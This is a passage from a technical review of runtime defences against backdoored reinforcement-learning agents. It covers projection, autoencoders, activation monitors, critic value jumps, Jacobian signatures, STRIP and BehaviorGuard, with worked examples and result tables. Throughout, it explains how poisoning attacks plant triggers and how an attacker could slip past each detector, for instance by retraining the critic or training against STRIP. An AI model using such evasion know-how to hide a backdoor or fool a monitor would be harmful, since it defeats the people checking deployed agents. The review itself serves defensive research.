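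The experimenters trained agents with four kinds of backdoor attack. Kiourti and colleagues developed TrojDRL. SleeperNets alters the rewards of stored episodes and shows the trigger over one continuous stretch of an episode. BadRL poisons only the steps where the choice of action matters most. Q-Incept adds fabricated experiences to the memory from which the agent learns. In all four, the trigger makes the telemetry show lower speeds and higher error rates than the true ones.

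For the main test, the experimenters took this disturbance, discarded the part inside the safe subspace, and used the rest as the trigger. Projection then achieved 100% *recovery* against all four attacks. Recovery compares three average returns:

recovery = (defended return − attacked return) / (clean return − attacked return)

A value of 0 means the defence didn't help, and 1 (100%) means it fully repaired the damage. The residual also worked well as an alarm, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00.

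The experimenters largely guaranteed this result by building the triggers to lie where projection removes them. The task is also forgiving, since the maintaining action is always correct.

This test is forgiving because the return mostly measures how often the agent picks the harmful action. The agent loses a fixed penalty each time it does. The attacked return was −0.16 without the penalty and −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12. Over a 50-step episode with γ = 0.99, an agent that always picks the harmful action loses 0.12 × 39.5, or about 4.74, in discounted penalties, which accounts for nearly the whole difference. A filter that replaced every observation with the average one would probably have scored almost as well as projection.

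A second test is more informative. The experimenters left the telemetry poisoning as it was, including the part inside the safe subspace:

| Attack | Share of the trigger outside | Length left after projection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% |

The values in the third column come from applying the formula above to the shares in the second, so they are approximate if those shares are averages over many observations. They make the failures less surprising. For SleeperNets, two thirds of the trigger's length lies outside the safe subspace, yet about three quarters of its length remains after projection.

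*ORAN-DEFEND* concludes that the share of the trigger outside the safe subspace is the sole predictor of recovery. Four data points can't establish that, especially when only one is a success and each comes from a different agent and attack. BadRL, the one success, was also a weaker attack, lowering the return only to −2.21, while the others lowered it to −4.65 or below. The recovery for SleeperNets is uncertain too, since one table gives 22.1% and another gives 7.5% for what appears to be the same setup, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A stronger test would keep one agent fixed and gradually rotate its trigger into the safe subspace to find the point at which the backdoor activates again.

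### Why the residual alarm fails and an autoencoder succeeds

The residual detected the same poisoning little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 for TrojDRL, 0.52 for Q-Incept and 0.62 for SleeperNets. A trigger entirely inside the safe subspace adds nothing to the residual, which would explain a failure to detect it. But these triggers had between 36% and 67% of their length outside the subspace, which might be expected to make them detectable.

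A trigger doesn't have to raise the residual, because the residual measures the whole observation and a trigger can cancel variation that was already there. Suppose the third sensor normally reads 1 or −1, and this variation lies outside the safe subspace, giving a residual of 1. If the attacker forces the sensor to read 0, the disturbance on that sensor has length 1, but the residual drops to 0. The poisoned telemetry seems to have worked this way. For TrojDRL, the average residual was lower with the trigger than without it, so an alarm that responds to large residuals would have rated the triggered observations as more normal than the clean ones.

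The information needed to spot the poisoning was still in the telemetry. A small neural network using features such as the ratios between measurements and their physical consistency separated clean from triggered observations perfectly on episodes it had not seen (AUROC 1.00). But it learned from labelled examples of both, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have. The result therefore shows that a detector could exist, but not how such a defender could build one.

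*ORAN-DEFEND* next tested an autoencoder, which doesn't have this problem because it learns only from clean telemetry. It compresses each observation from 160 numbers to 24, then reconstructs all 160. During training, it receives clean observations with noise added and learns to restore the originals. At run time, the agent acts on the reconstructed observation.

| Attack | Projection | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, then projection |
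|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 22.1% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Q-Incept | 0.1% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| TrojDRL | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are recoveries against the full poisoning. Projection can only keep or discard a direction, while an autoencoder can represent a rule about which values occur together. In the wall with two tiles, it could learn that clean play produces only three of the four states, and rebuild the fourth as something close to an allowed state. In the telemetry, it could learn which speeds occur with which error rates and signal strengths, and replace a combination that breaks the pattern.

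These recoveries show that the autoencoder blocks the triggers, but the task hardly tests whether it preserves the information an agent needs. The autoencoder's mean squared error on held-out clean data was 0.124. Since the experimenters had scaled each of the 160 numbers to a variance of 1, it lost roughly an eighth of the clean variation. An agent that should always choose the same action can still perform well despite that loss. In Breakout, however, the ball takes up very few pixels, and an autoencoder could lose it while rebuilding the rest of the screen almost perfectly. *ORAN-DEFEND* didn't test the missing tile, and it has no equivalent of the projection theorem for its autoencoder. An attacker who expects an autoencoder could also look for triggers that survive one.

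Every linear projection passes the part of a trigger that lies in its own subspace, and *ORAN-DEFEND* describes the failure as a limit of any such projection. But a defender can choose a different subspace, and an accidental change of subspace helped against one of the attacks.

### When the calibration data contain the trigger

The experimenters re-estimated the safe subspace from calibration data in which 10% of the observations were poisoned. A defender could end up with such data by recording live traffic instead of running the agent in a trusted environment. Against the full poisoning, recovery fell from 99.9% to 0% for BadRL and from 7.5% to 6.7% for SleeperNets, and stayed at 0% for TrojDRL. It rose from 0% to 33% for Q-Incept, and the paper does not explain this increase.

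The collapse for BadRL is expected, because projection keeps the directions in which the calibration data vary most, and a trigger that appears in only some observations adds variance along its own direction. If a trigger of length x appears in a fraction p of the observations, the added variance is p(1 − p)x².

The three sensors had clean variances of 4, 1 and 0.01. Suppose a trigger that adds 4 to the third sensor appears in 10% of the calibration data. This raises the third sensor's variance by 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 1.44, to 1.45, which is higher than the second sensor's. A defender who keeps two directions will then keep the trigger and discard a useful sensor. A trigger of 3 would add only 0.81 to the variance, so the third sensor would still rank last and projection would still remove nearly all of the trigger. Large triggers are therefore the most likely to get into a contaminated subspace,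 although with clean calibration data a large trigger in a discarded direction is the easiest to notice.

In the test where the triggers lay outside the clean subspace, recovery stayed at 100% for all four attacks despite contamination. *ORAN-DEFEND* takes this as evidence that projection tolerates mild contamination. However, the clean and contaminated subspaces were about 79 degrees apart on average, and 90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common. The agent still chose correctly with almost entirely different information, which looks more like further evidence that it needs little from its observations to do this task. It is also surprising that poisoning a tenth of the data would replace nearly all of the 20 directions, so the result needs repeating on a task where the right action changes from step to step.

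### The cost in score

Yu and colleagues measured what projection costs an agent when nobody is attacking, as part of a comparison of several defences with their own method, BehaviorGuard. They ran projection on three Atari games and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | Clean, no filter | Clean, with projection | Triggered, no filter | Triggered, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
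| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

Projection reduced the agents' clean scores by 46% to 61%. Under attack, it recovered 45% to 52% of the points lost to the trigger. In Breakout, the filtered agent scored about the same with and without the trigger, which suggests that projection removed the patch and that the shortfall came from the filter itself. In Space Invaders, the filtered agent scored 147 points higher under attack than in clean play, which is harder to explain. That gap is too large to be chance over 1,000 episodes, unless the scores came from different sets of agents.

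If these figures are representative, projection is rarely worth using. Let q be the fraction of episodes in which the trigger appears. In Breakout, the unfiltered agent averages 445 − 412q and the filtered one about 212 + 9q, so the filter improves the average score only when q is above roughly 55%. The break-even points for the other two games are 58% and 53%. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would use the trigger far less often. A defender might still use the filter if a triggered episode meant a crash instead of a lost game, but permanently halving the agent's performance is a large sacrifice.

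Yu and colleagues probably gave projection too little data. They appear to have calibrated it on 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or no more than 20,000 observations. For Breakout, the results of Bharti and colleagues suggest that a defender needs about 65,000 observations from continuous play, more than three times as many. Many of the 20,000 would also be nearly identical screens. A projection built from them will discard parts of the game that the agent needs.

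The other two Breakout experiments support this explanation, because with more than 30,000 samples the filtered agent kept its clean score despite the corner patch. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor scores to defective projection of every observation, but in Breakout the calibration is at least as likely a cause. Their figures are more useful as a measure of how much projection lowers scores when clean data are scarce. Space Invaders and Seaquest have no runs with more data for comparison.

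### The cost in time

Yu and colleagues also timed the defences on a current high-end graphics card. Running a backdoored agent for 1,000 episodes took 13.75 minutes without a filter and about 77 minutes with projection, 5.6 times as long. Preparing the subspace beforehand took about another 56 minutes. If the limit of 2,000 steps per episode also applied to these runs, projection added at least 1.9 milliseconds per step.

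Most of this overhead comes from the size of the observation. A Breakout observation has 28,224 dimensions, so applying the projection as a single matrix takes about 797 million multiplications per step, and storing that matrix at 32-bit precision takes 3.2 gigabytes. *ORAN-DEFEND* instead measures the observation along the kept directions and rebuilds it from those values. With 20 directions out of 160, this takes 6,400 multiplications, a trivial amount for a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

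The same shortcut would slow down projection in Breakout, because two passes over 20,000 directions take more multiplications than applying the full matrix. A defender could instead compute the observation's components along the 8,224 discarded directions and subtract them, which gives the same result with about 464 million multiplications. That is around 40% less arithmetic than the full matrix requires, though running time would not necessarily fall by the same proportion.

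Vyas and colleagues reported a much longer running time of several days for their sanitization, more than training the agent had taken. They concluded that the method suits neither fast nor slow responses to an attack. They didn't report how much of this time was preparation. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of 28,224³, or 2.2 × 10¹³, operations, which a modern computer can finish well within a day. Collecting one observation from each of 32,768 games could easily take longer, and their experiments also repeated the procedure for many sample sizes and dimensions. Only the computation done at each step would delay the agent's response to an attack.

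## Detection from neural activations and value estimates

The missing-tile trigger survived projection because every part of it varies in clean play. The backdoored agent still responded to it, so some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the screen and the chosen action, must have differed from those for a similar screen without the trigger. A defender who has the agent's weights can read the activations at every step and look for unusual ones. A defender who also has the critic could watch for sudden changes in the return it predicts, although nobody seems to have tested this as a runtime defence.

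### Why an ordinary screen can produce unusual activations

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. In the earlier example of a wall with two tiles, where 1 stands for a missing tile, clean play produces (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the trigger is (0, 1). Suppose a neuron with this function subtracts the first number from the second. Its activation is 0 for all three clean states and 1 for the trigger, even though each tile's value in the trigger also occurs in clean play.

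Training favours something like this neuron because the attacker rewards a different action when the gap appears. But the network could also spread the information over many neurons, so that each stays within its usual range and only the combination is new. For example, two neurons might always be high or low together in clean play, while the trigger makes one high and the other low. A check on individual neurons would miss that. An attacker who runs the training could encourage the network to spread the information this way by penalizing activations that leave their normal range.

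Vyas and colleagues claim that a trigger produces distinct activation patterns no matter how well the attacker hides it in the environment. The activations must differ in some way if the agent behaves differently, but a particular test may not detect the difference.

### The LavaWorld experiment

Vyas and colleagues looked for such differences in LavaWorld, the grid world where a cross of lava squares triggers the backdoor. Each episode has a wall of lava at a random position, with one gap for the agent to get through, and three extra lava squares in a row. The extra squares form the trigger only when they line up with the wall to make a cross, so the agent sees all the parts of the trigger in clean play. It can see seven squares ahead and three to each side.

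Vyas and colleagues trained a benign agent and a backdoored one over 60 million frames. When the trigger, a cross, was present, the attacker's reward for walking into lava mimicked the real reward for reaching the goal. The network might therefore have learned to respond to the cross as it did to the goal, and its activations would then have looked normal. To check this, they compared 3,219 samples from 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view against 3,682 samples from 1,000 episodes with the goal in view. They recorded all 256 neurons of the policy network and tested each one separately for a difference between the two sets.

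Many neurons responded differently, some strongly, and activations were generally more spread out when the trigger was in view. This suggests that the network does not simply confuse the cross with a goal. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor causes the difference, because a benign agent's neurons would probably also respond differently to lava than to the goal. Vyas and colleagues had a benign agent but do not report the same comparison for it. Also, with 256 tests at the 5% significance level, about 13 neurons would appear to differ by chance.

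The detector itself does not need this comparison, since it learns only from clean data:

1. Run the agent for 10,000 clean episodes and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. Give each neuron a lower and an upper limit, taken from the quantiles of its clean activations. With limits at 2% and 98%, 2% of the neuron's clean activations lie below the lower limit and 2% above the upper one.
3. While the agent runs, count the activations outside their limits.
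4. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

Vyas and colleagues tested every pairing of three lower limits (0.5%, 1% and 2%) with three upper limits (98%, 99% and 99.5%), trying 80 thresholds for each of the nine pairs. The best detector used limits of 2% and 98%. It caught 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones. How much those false alarms matter in practice depends on how rare triggers are. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered episodes caught, was 0.94. This score is consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes. With 100 of each, the detector would raise 92 correct alarms and 3 false ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.94.

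The detector also requires very little extra computation, because the network already computes the activations to choose an action. Checking 64 neurons adds only 128 comparisons per observation.

### What the count means

In clean data, each neuron is outside the 2% and 98% limits 4% of the time. With 64 neurons, the average count per observation is therefore

64 × 0.04 = 2.56

With limits of 0.5% and 99.5%, the average count is 0.64. Correlation between neurons doesn't change these averages, but it does change the spread around them. If the 64 neurons were independent, the count would exceed 7 on only about 0.4% of clean observations. If they all left their limits at the same moments, the count would be 64 on 4% of observations and 0 on the rest, with the same average of 2.56. Any threshold from 1 to 63 would then give false alarms on 4% of observations. Real neurons are somewhere in between,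 so a defender has to measure the distribution of the count in clean play because it cannot be calculated from the limits.

It is unclear how Vyas and colleagues turned counts into a verdict on an episode. Their thresholds went up to 80, but a count for a single observation of 64 neurons could never exceed 64. They justify the thresholds by referring to a network of 256 neurons, for which the average clean count would be 10.24. Alternatively, they may have added up the counts over the whole episode. A clean episode of 20 steps would then have an average count of about 51, and one of 40 steps about 102, so the detector would tend to flag an agent that was merely slow. Or they may have averaged each neuron's activations over an episode before checking the limits.

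A detector that uses a count for each observation can raise an alarm immediately, while one that uses an average over the episode has to wait until the end. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human after an alarm, but their results don't show whether the alarm came before the agent stepped into the lava. If each sample in their comparison was one observation with the trigger in view, the trigger was visible for only about three observations per episode, and the detector would have to act within those.

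### How far the result can be trusted

The 92% figure comes from one backdoored agent with one trigger in one small environment. Vyas and colleagues did not test the detector on the missing tile in Breakout, the trigger that had motivated it.

They also chose the best of 720 combinations of limits and thresholds by comparing F1 scores, which requires triggered episodes that a defender doesn't have. With only clean data, a defender can choose a threshold that flags 3% of clean episodes but cannot know how many triggered episodes it will catch. Most of the nine pairs of limits had an AUROC above 0.95, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the detector's ability to separate triggered from clean episodes did not depend on one lucky pair.

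The paper reports a highest AUROC of 0.96 in the introduction but 0.98 in the results, and describes the detector as using 64 neurons in one passage and seemingly 256 in another. The difference in AUROC is too small to affect the conclusion, but someone trying to reproduce the detector would need to know how many neurons it uses.

Checking combinations of neurons as well as single ones would be a natural improvement. For example, a defender could apply the projection method to activations instead of observations and raise an alarm when the residual is large. The calculation would be easy, with 256 activations instead of 28,224 pixels. It would detect a pair of neurons departing from their usual joint pattern only if the safe subspace excluded the direction of that departure. Vyas and colleagues suggest more advanced classifiers and classifiers that track activations over time, but tested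 neither.

### Correcting activations during the run

The LavaWorld detector can recognize an attack but, as Yu and colleagues point out, does nothing to counter it. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, FIRE, that tries to repair the activations in image classifiers. FIRE assumes that in at least one layer, the trigger shifts the activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction for every image. Subtracting that shift and running the remaining layers should then give the correct label.

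In the two-tile wall, the trigger raises the output of the tile-comparing neuron from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from that output would hide the trigger from later layers, and other neurons could still carry information about which tiles are missing. Projection could erase the gap only by blurring the tiles.

Ahlers and colleagues first measured the shift from 100 pairs of images with and without a known trigger. They tested seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset, using small photographs and traffic signs. Correcting the best layer in each case brought accuracy on triggered images within one percentage point of the network's clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 cases. In the worst case, accuracy was 84.1% on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones. Accuracy also depended on the choice of layer. In one network, correcting the third of five layers against an attack that warps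 the whole image gave 89.7% accuracy, while correcting the second gave 7.3%.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such pairs. The runtime version of FIRE therefore starts with 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that another detector has already flagged. For each layer, it estimates the shift in two ways and averages the results:

- It subtracts the average clean activations from the average flagged ones.
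- It blurs and recolours each flagged image and subtracts the resulting activations from the original ones, on the assumption that such changes damage the trigger more than the real content.

FIRE updates both estimates with every flagged image. It then tries the correction layer by layer, starting with the earliest, and accepts the first correction that changes the predicted label.

By the tenth flagged image, FIRE's accuracy ranged from 42% to 89% across the 21 cases. In every case it was more accurate than ZIP, a method that cleans the image with a generative model. ZIP takes about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image, while FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds. FIRE's first attempts were often poor. In one case, its accuracy rose from 23% on the first image to 86% on the tenth. In three cases, accuracy was lower on the tenth image than on the first.

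Nobody seems to have published a test of FIRE or a similar correction on reinforcement learning agents, and Ahlers and colleagues list the restriction to image models as a limitation. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, warn that detection methods often fail when researchers move them from one kind of AI to another. Several features of agents would make the move difficult for FIRE:

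- FIRE needs a number of flagged inputs to learn the shift. An agent in LavaWorld may see the trigger about three times before it is in the lava. In Breakout there is more time, since the agent of Kiourti and colleagues survived for 24 triggered states on average.
- Consecutive observations show nearly the same scene. The difference between flagged and clean averages would therefore contain the scene as well as the trigger, and subtracting it could remove information about where the agent is.
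- FIRE accepts any correction that changes the output. A new label is often the right one when the backdoor forces a single wrong label, but an agent that stops choosing the attacker's action may still choose a bad one.
- FIRE treats every flagged input as triggered. If the detector was wrong, the correction could make a healthy agent misbehave.

A defender could reduce the first two problems by collecting flagged steps from many episodes, but this would work only after many attacks.

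### The jump a critic might show

The critic offers a different signal, because an attacker who plants a backdoor with false rewards also changes what the critic learns. Guo and Huang say that malicious steps are difficult to identify without the critic (also called the value network) and the agent's parameters. The following calculation, derived from how critics learn, shows what a defender who had the critic might see. No experiment has confirmed it for a backdoored agent.

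Let V(s) be the critic's estimate of the return from state s. The temporal-difference error compares the estimate at one step with what the next step reveals:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The error is close to zero if the critic's estimate was about right, and positive if the situation turns out better than the critic predicted.

Suppose that during training the attacker paid +1 at every triggered step and, once the trigger appeared, left it on for good. With γ = 0.99, the return from a triggered state was 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, so the critic may learn a value near 100 for it. During deployment, the attacker shows the trigger but pays nothing. If the clean state just before was worth 20 and the environment gives no reward, the errors are:

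| Event | Calculation | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger appears | 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 20 | +79 |
| The trigger stays, with no reward | 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 | −1 |
| The trigger disappears | 0 + 0.99 × 20 − 100 | −80.2 |

If the trigger stays on forever, the discounted sum of these errors is 79 − 99 = −20. This equals the return the agent received, 0, minus the return the critic originally predicted, 20.

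The jump of 79 would be especially useful because the defender can calculate it as soon as the first triggered observation arrives, before the agent has acted on it. Even in LavaWorld, an alarm at that point would come early enough to stop the agent.

The later errors of −1 would be much harder to use because a critic's errors also vary in clean play. If those errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 225 steps for an average of −1 to be three standard errors from zero, but the backdoored Breakout agent lost a life after about 24 steps.

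### When the jump would be small

The value of 100 depends on the trigger staying on in training. If the attacker shows it only briefly, the critic learns that normal play soon resumes. Suppose each triggered step in training was followed by another with probability p, and otherwise by a clean state worth 20. The value of a triggered state then satisfies

V = 1 + γ(pV + (1 − p) × 20)

Solving for V gives the following jumps:

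| Average length of the trigger in training | p | Value of a triggered state | Error when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 20.8 | +0.6 |
| 10 steps | 0.9 | 27.3 | +7.1 |
| 100 steps | 0.99 | 60.2 | +39.6 |
| Forever | 1 | 100 | +79 |

The first row may be closest to the attack of Kiourti and colleagues, who altered only one training state in 4,000. Vyas and colleagues say their version of that attack places the trigger at uniform intervals. If the altered states were isolated, the expected jump would be 0.6, hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

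The critic's value estimate also rises in clean play when the agent's prospects improve. In LavaWorld, it should rise when the goal comes into view, and the attacker's reward there mimicked the reward for reaching the goal. A value monitor might therefore not flag the cross until the agent walked into the lava and the expected reward did not come. The policy network's neurons still distinguished the cross from the goal, so monitoring activations has an advantage in this case.

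No one appears to have published a runtime detector based on this signal. The defences that Yu and colleagues survey include none, although several look for abnormal rewards before retraining the agent.

### Judging a whole policy by its sensitivity

The closest published method tests the policy instead of monitoring it as it runs. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacobians to look for discrepancies in how an agent evaluates observations when it chooses an action. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that measure how much each output of a network changes in response to a slight change in each number in the observation.

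For example, a normal LavaWorld agent should become less inclined to move forward as the square ahead becomes more lava-like, so the derivative should be negative. A backdoored agent has learned that lava can bring reward, which may weaken its aversion to lava even without the trigger. Reese and colleagues show a case in which a benign agent's sensitivities push it away from the lava but a backdoored agent's do not.

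According to their account, the defender collects a set of clean states and calculates the Jacobians of the action outputs and the value output at each one. Vyas and colleagues describe the same quantities as sensitivities of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average action in that state. The defender feeds the Jacobians, along with measures of how evenly the agent spreads its action probabilities, to a neural network that classifies the agent as benign or backdoored. The classifier's output does not depend on the order of the states, and it is trained on agents already known to be benign or backdoored.

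The Jacobian method reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one set of lava-world agents from the programme's benchmarks and, without further tuning, 0.98 on a second set with randomized lava worlds. Acharya and colleagues report that it also works on agents with modified network architectures. These AUROC figures are not comparable with those for the activation detector, because they measure how well the method classifies whole agents rather than episodes. The method can reject an agent before deployment without seeing a trigger, but it does not detect when an attack begins.

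The main drawback is the need for a collection of trained models. The benchmark that Vyas and colleagues describe has 300 models for training and testing, which they consider impractical for users in areas such as autonomous driving, who lack the resources to train many versions of an agent. The models in the collection also have to resemble the agent being tested. Both sets of results come from lava worlds, so they provide little evidence of how well a classifier trained on such agents would work on one that plays Breakout or runs a radio network.

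### The missing critic and the attacker's control over it

Detecting the value jump and using the value-output version of the Jacobian method both require the critic, which suppliers often leave out. A defender can't easily replace it, because a new critic trained by running the agent in a clean environment would get no false rewards and so would never learn the inflated value that produces the jump. The new critic's value estimates might fall later, as any good critic's would after the agent made a series of mistakes.

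Another weakness of a critic that comes with the agent is that the attacker may have trained it to hide the backdoor. The agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so after installing the backdoor, the attacker can retrain the critic to give ordinary values for triggered states. This removes the jump in value estimates without changing the agent's behavior. Activations of the policy network are harder to disguise this way, because changing them can also change the agent's actions.

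Computing temporal-difference errors also requires rewards. A game supplies them, but a deployed car or radio controller may not measure its reward at every step. The defender can then monitor only the change in the critic's estimate, which is enough to detect a large jump but not the small errors that follow.

### Attacks that leave rewards looking normal

Even a complete and accurate critic may not reveal newer backdoors. An agent learns to prefer the attacker's action if it leads to a higher return than the alternatives, even if returns are not high overall. For example, an attacker could set the returns under the trigger to 20.5 for the target action and 19.5 for the others. Training will then favour the target action, while the value of the state stays close to its clean level of 20. The backdoor therefore works without a noticeable jump in the value estimate when the trigger appears.

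*SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, describes an attack that gives the attacker this kind of control because it alters the rewards in episodes the agent has already completed. The attacker can see what happened after each triggered step and choose the false reward accordingly. The attacker could keep the total near its clean value, or cancel all the later rewards and leave only +1 for the target action. In the second case, the triggered state would be worth about 1, and the error when the trigger appeared would be 0.99 × 1 − 20, or about −19. A defender who watched only for upward jumps would miss this drop. Nobody appears to have measured which pattern the SleeperNets attack leaves in a critic.

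*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that works under strict limits on rewards. The attacker takes training steps where the agent chose an action with a high return, inserts the trigger into the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns that the target action leads to a high return when the trigger is present. That return can be one the agent actually earned, so the critic need not learn an extraordinary value. If the altered steps had an average return of 25, the error at the start of an attack would be 0.99 × 25 − 20, or about +5. After that, the critic's estimates would fall as the agent's mistakes took effect, as they do after mistakes without a trigger.

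*Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes an attack for someone who controls the simulator but can neither see nor change the agent's rewards, so there are no false rewards that could inflate the critic's estimate. Yu and colleagues expect reward-based defences in general to miss attacks when rewards look normal while the backdoor is active.

The results of Acharya and colleagues don't show whether Jacobians would still reveal such attacks, because their benchmark agents date from 2023, before SleeperNets and adversarial inception appeared. Sensitivities don't depend on the level of the rewards the way the jump does, so they may detect the newer backdoors more reliably, but this needs testing on agents that carry them. The activation detector needs the same testing, since the LavaWorld attacker used a conspicuous reward for walking into lava. A backdoor that relied on smaller differences in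 return might also produce smaller differences in activations.

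## Detection from shifts in action probabilities

An attacker can keep training rewards looking normal, but the backdoor is useless unless it changes what the agent does. A defender who can read the agent's action probabilities can look for that change without access to the weights or the critic. The simplest method comes from image classification and checks whether something in the observation makes the agent keep choosing one action. BehaviorGuard, a newer method for agents, compares the probabilities with those from clean play.

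### Blending the observation with clean ones

A corner patch forces the attacker's choice whatever else is on the screen. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggers. It superimposes an incoming image on clean ones, which should make a classifier's prediction uncertain. If the image contains a patch that survives the blending, the classifier still gives the attacker's label with near certainty.

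For an agent, the procedure at each step is:

1. Blend the current observation with N clean observations drawn at random from a recorded set.
2. Run the policy on each blend and calculate the entropy of its action probabilities, H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_M log₂ y_M), where y₁ to y_M are the probabilities of the M actions.
3. Average the N entropies, and raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

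With two actions, the entropy is 0 bits when the agent is certain and 1 bit when both actions are equally likely. Here are three possible outcomes for an agent that can move left or right, with N = 3:

| Situation | Probability of left in the three blends | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, and the blends confuse the agent | 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Triggered, and the patch forces left | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 |
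| Clean, but the agent is confident about every blend | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 |

The third row would be a false alarm. The agent's preferred action changes from blend to blend, as it should for a clean input, but the agent is confident each time. Gao and colleagues describe their measure as the randomness of the predicted classes, but their formula measures the network's average confidence. A defender could instead take the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which would be 0.92 for the third row and still 0.08 for the second.

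Setting the threshold requires only clean data. Gao and colleagues assumed that the entropies of clean images are normally distributed and set the threshold at the 1st percentile, so STRIP flags about 1% of clean images. With this threshold, STRIP detected every triggered image in four of their five combinations of dataset and trigger, and missed 1.85% in the fifth. They usually used 100 blends, but 10 were enough on a traffic-sign dataset, where the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds to classify one image.

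In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used an agent's policy entropy, without blending, to recognize states the agent had not seen in training. Guo and Huang tested STRIP itself for backdoor detection on three Atari agents with patch triggers. It separated triggered from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.88 in Pong, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.92 in Space Invaders, the best result of any method they compared on those triggers. On hard-coded backdoors, it performed at chance level.

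Those tests used a targeted attack, where the patch always triggers the same action. The untargeted attack of Kiourti and colleagues makes the agent act almost at random, which would raise the entropy instead of lowering it. Detection would probably also fail for the missing tile in Breakout, because blending the screen with others fills the gap with half-visible tiles. Gao and colleagues also say that STRIP is ineffective against a trigger that works only on some classes of image. The equivalent for an agent would be a trigger that works only in some situations.

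An attacker can also train a backdoor to evade STRIP. Gao and colleagues gave random labels to blends of triggered images during training. Triggered and clean images then had similar entropies, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. The attack could still be noticed because clean images now had entropies above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. Such high entropy would be harder to recognize as abnormal in an agent that often has several equally good actions.

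### How BehaviorGuard scores a step

Yu and colleagues designed BehaviorGuard, which the IJCAI conference accepted in 2026, to work without any assumption about the trigger. The defender first records clean runs and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probability that the agent gives to each action. At each later step, the drift score for an agent with K actions is

D = ½ · [((p₁ − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε))² + … + ((p_K − μ_K)/(σ_K + ε))²]

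where p₁ to p_K are the current action probabilities and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a Breakout agent has three actions and its patch makes it stand still:

| | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability in clean play | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation in clean play | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability at this step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Deviation, in standard deviations | −1.5 | −1.5 | 6 |

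The score is ½ × (2.25 + 2.25 + 36) = 20.25. A step with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would score 0.25. The average score over the clean data is always half the number of actions, here 1.5, because each squared deviation averages 1.

### From scores to a verdict and a correction

BehaviorGuard uses the scores in two ways. To judge a whole run, it combines the average score with a tail statistic, which is the share of steps with unusual scores. To find these steps, it places a narrow bell curve on each recorded score and adds the curves to estimate the density, or how common each score is. A score is unusual if its density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs.

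The method then expresses each number as standard deviations from its average on clean runs, adds the two and divides the sum by √2. A run with an average score 3 standard deviations above normal and a tail statistic 2 above normal gets 5/√2, or about 3.5. BehaviorGuard reports a possible backdoor if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

The published algorithm estimates the density from the scores of the run under examination. If a trigger stays on for half of the run, high scores become common and their density is no longer low. The average score would still rise, so the tail statistic helps mainly with triggers that appear briefly.

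The correction during the run is simpler and uses only the drift score:

1. Compare the score with a threshold, the 95th percentile of the scores from clean steps.
2. If each of the last five scores, including the current one, exceeds the threshold, treat the agent as being in an abnormal state.
3. In that state, replace the agent's action with a reference action with probability 0.5. Otherwise leave the action alone.

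The reference action for step t is the most common action at step t across the clean runs. After the last recorded step, T, the lookup starts again from the beginning.

### Scores with and without the defence

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on four Atari games, three of the two-player games that Wang and colleagues had used in their attack, and cooperative teams trained with the algorithms QMIX and COMA. The Atari figures below are average scores over 1,000 episodes, and the rest are win rates. The recoveries are calculated from these figures with the formula given earlier.

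| Task | Clean | Attacked | BehaviorGuard | Recovery | STRIP | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 1.18 | 445 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 1.10 | 796 | 1.12 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | 1.00 | – | – |
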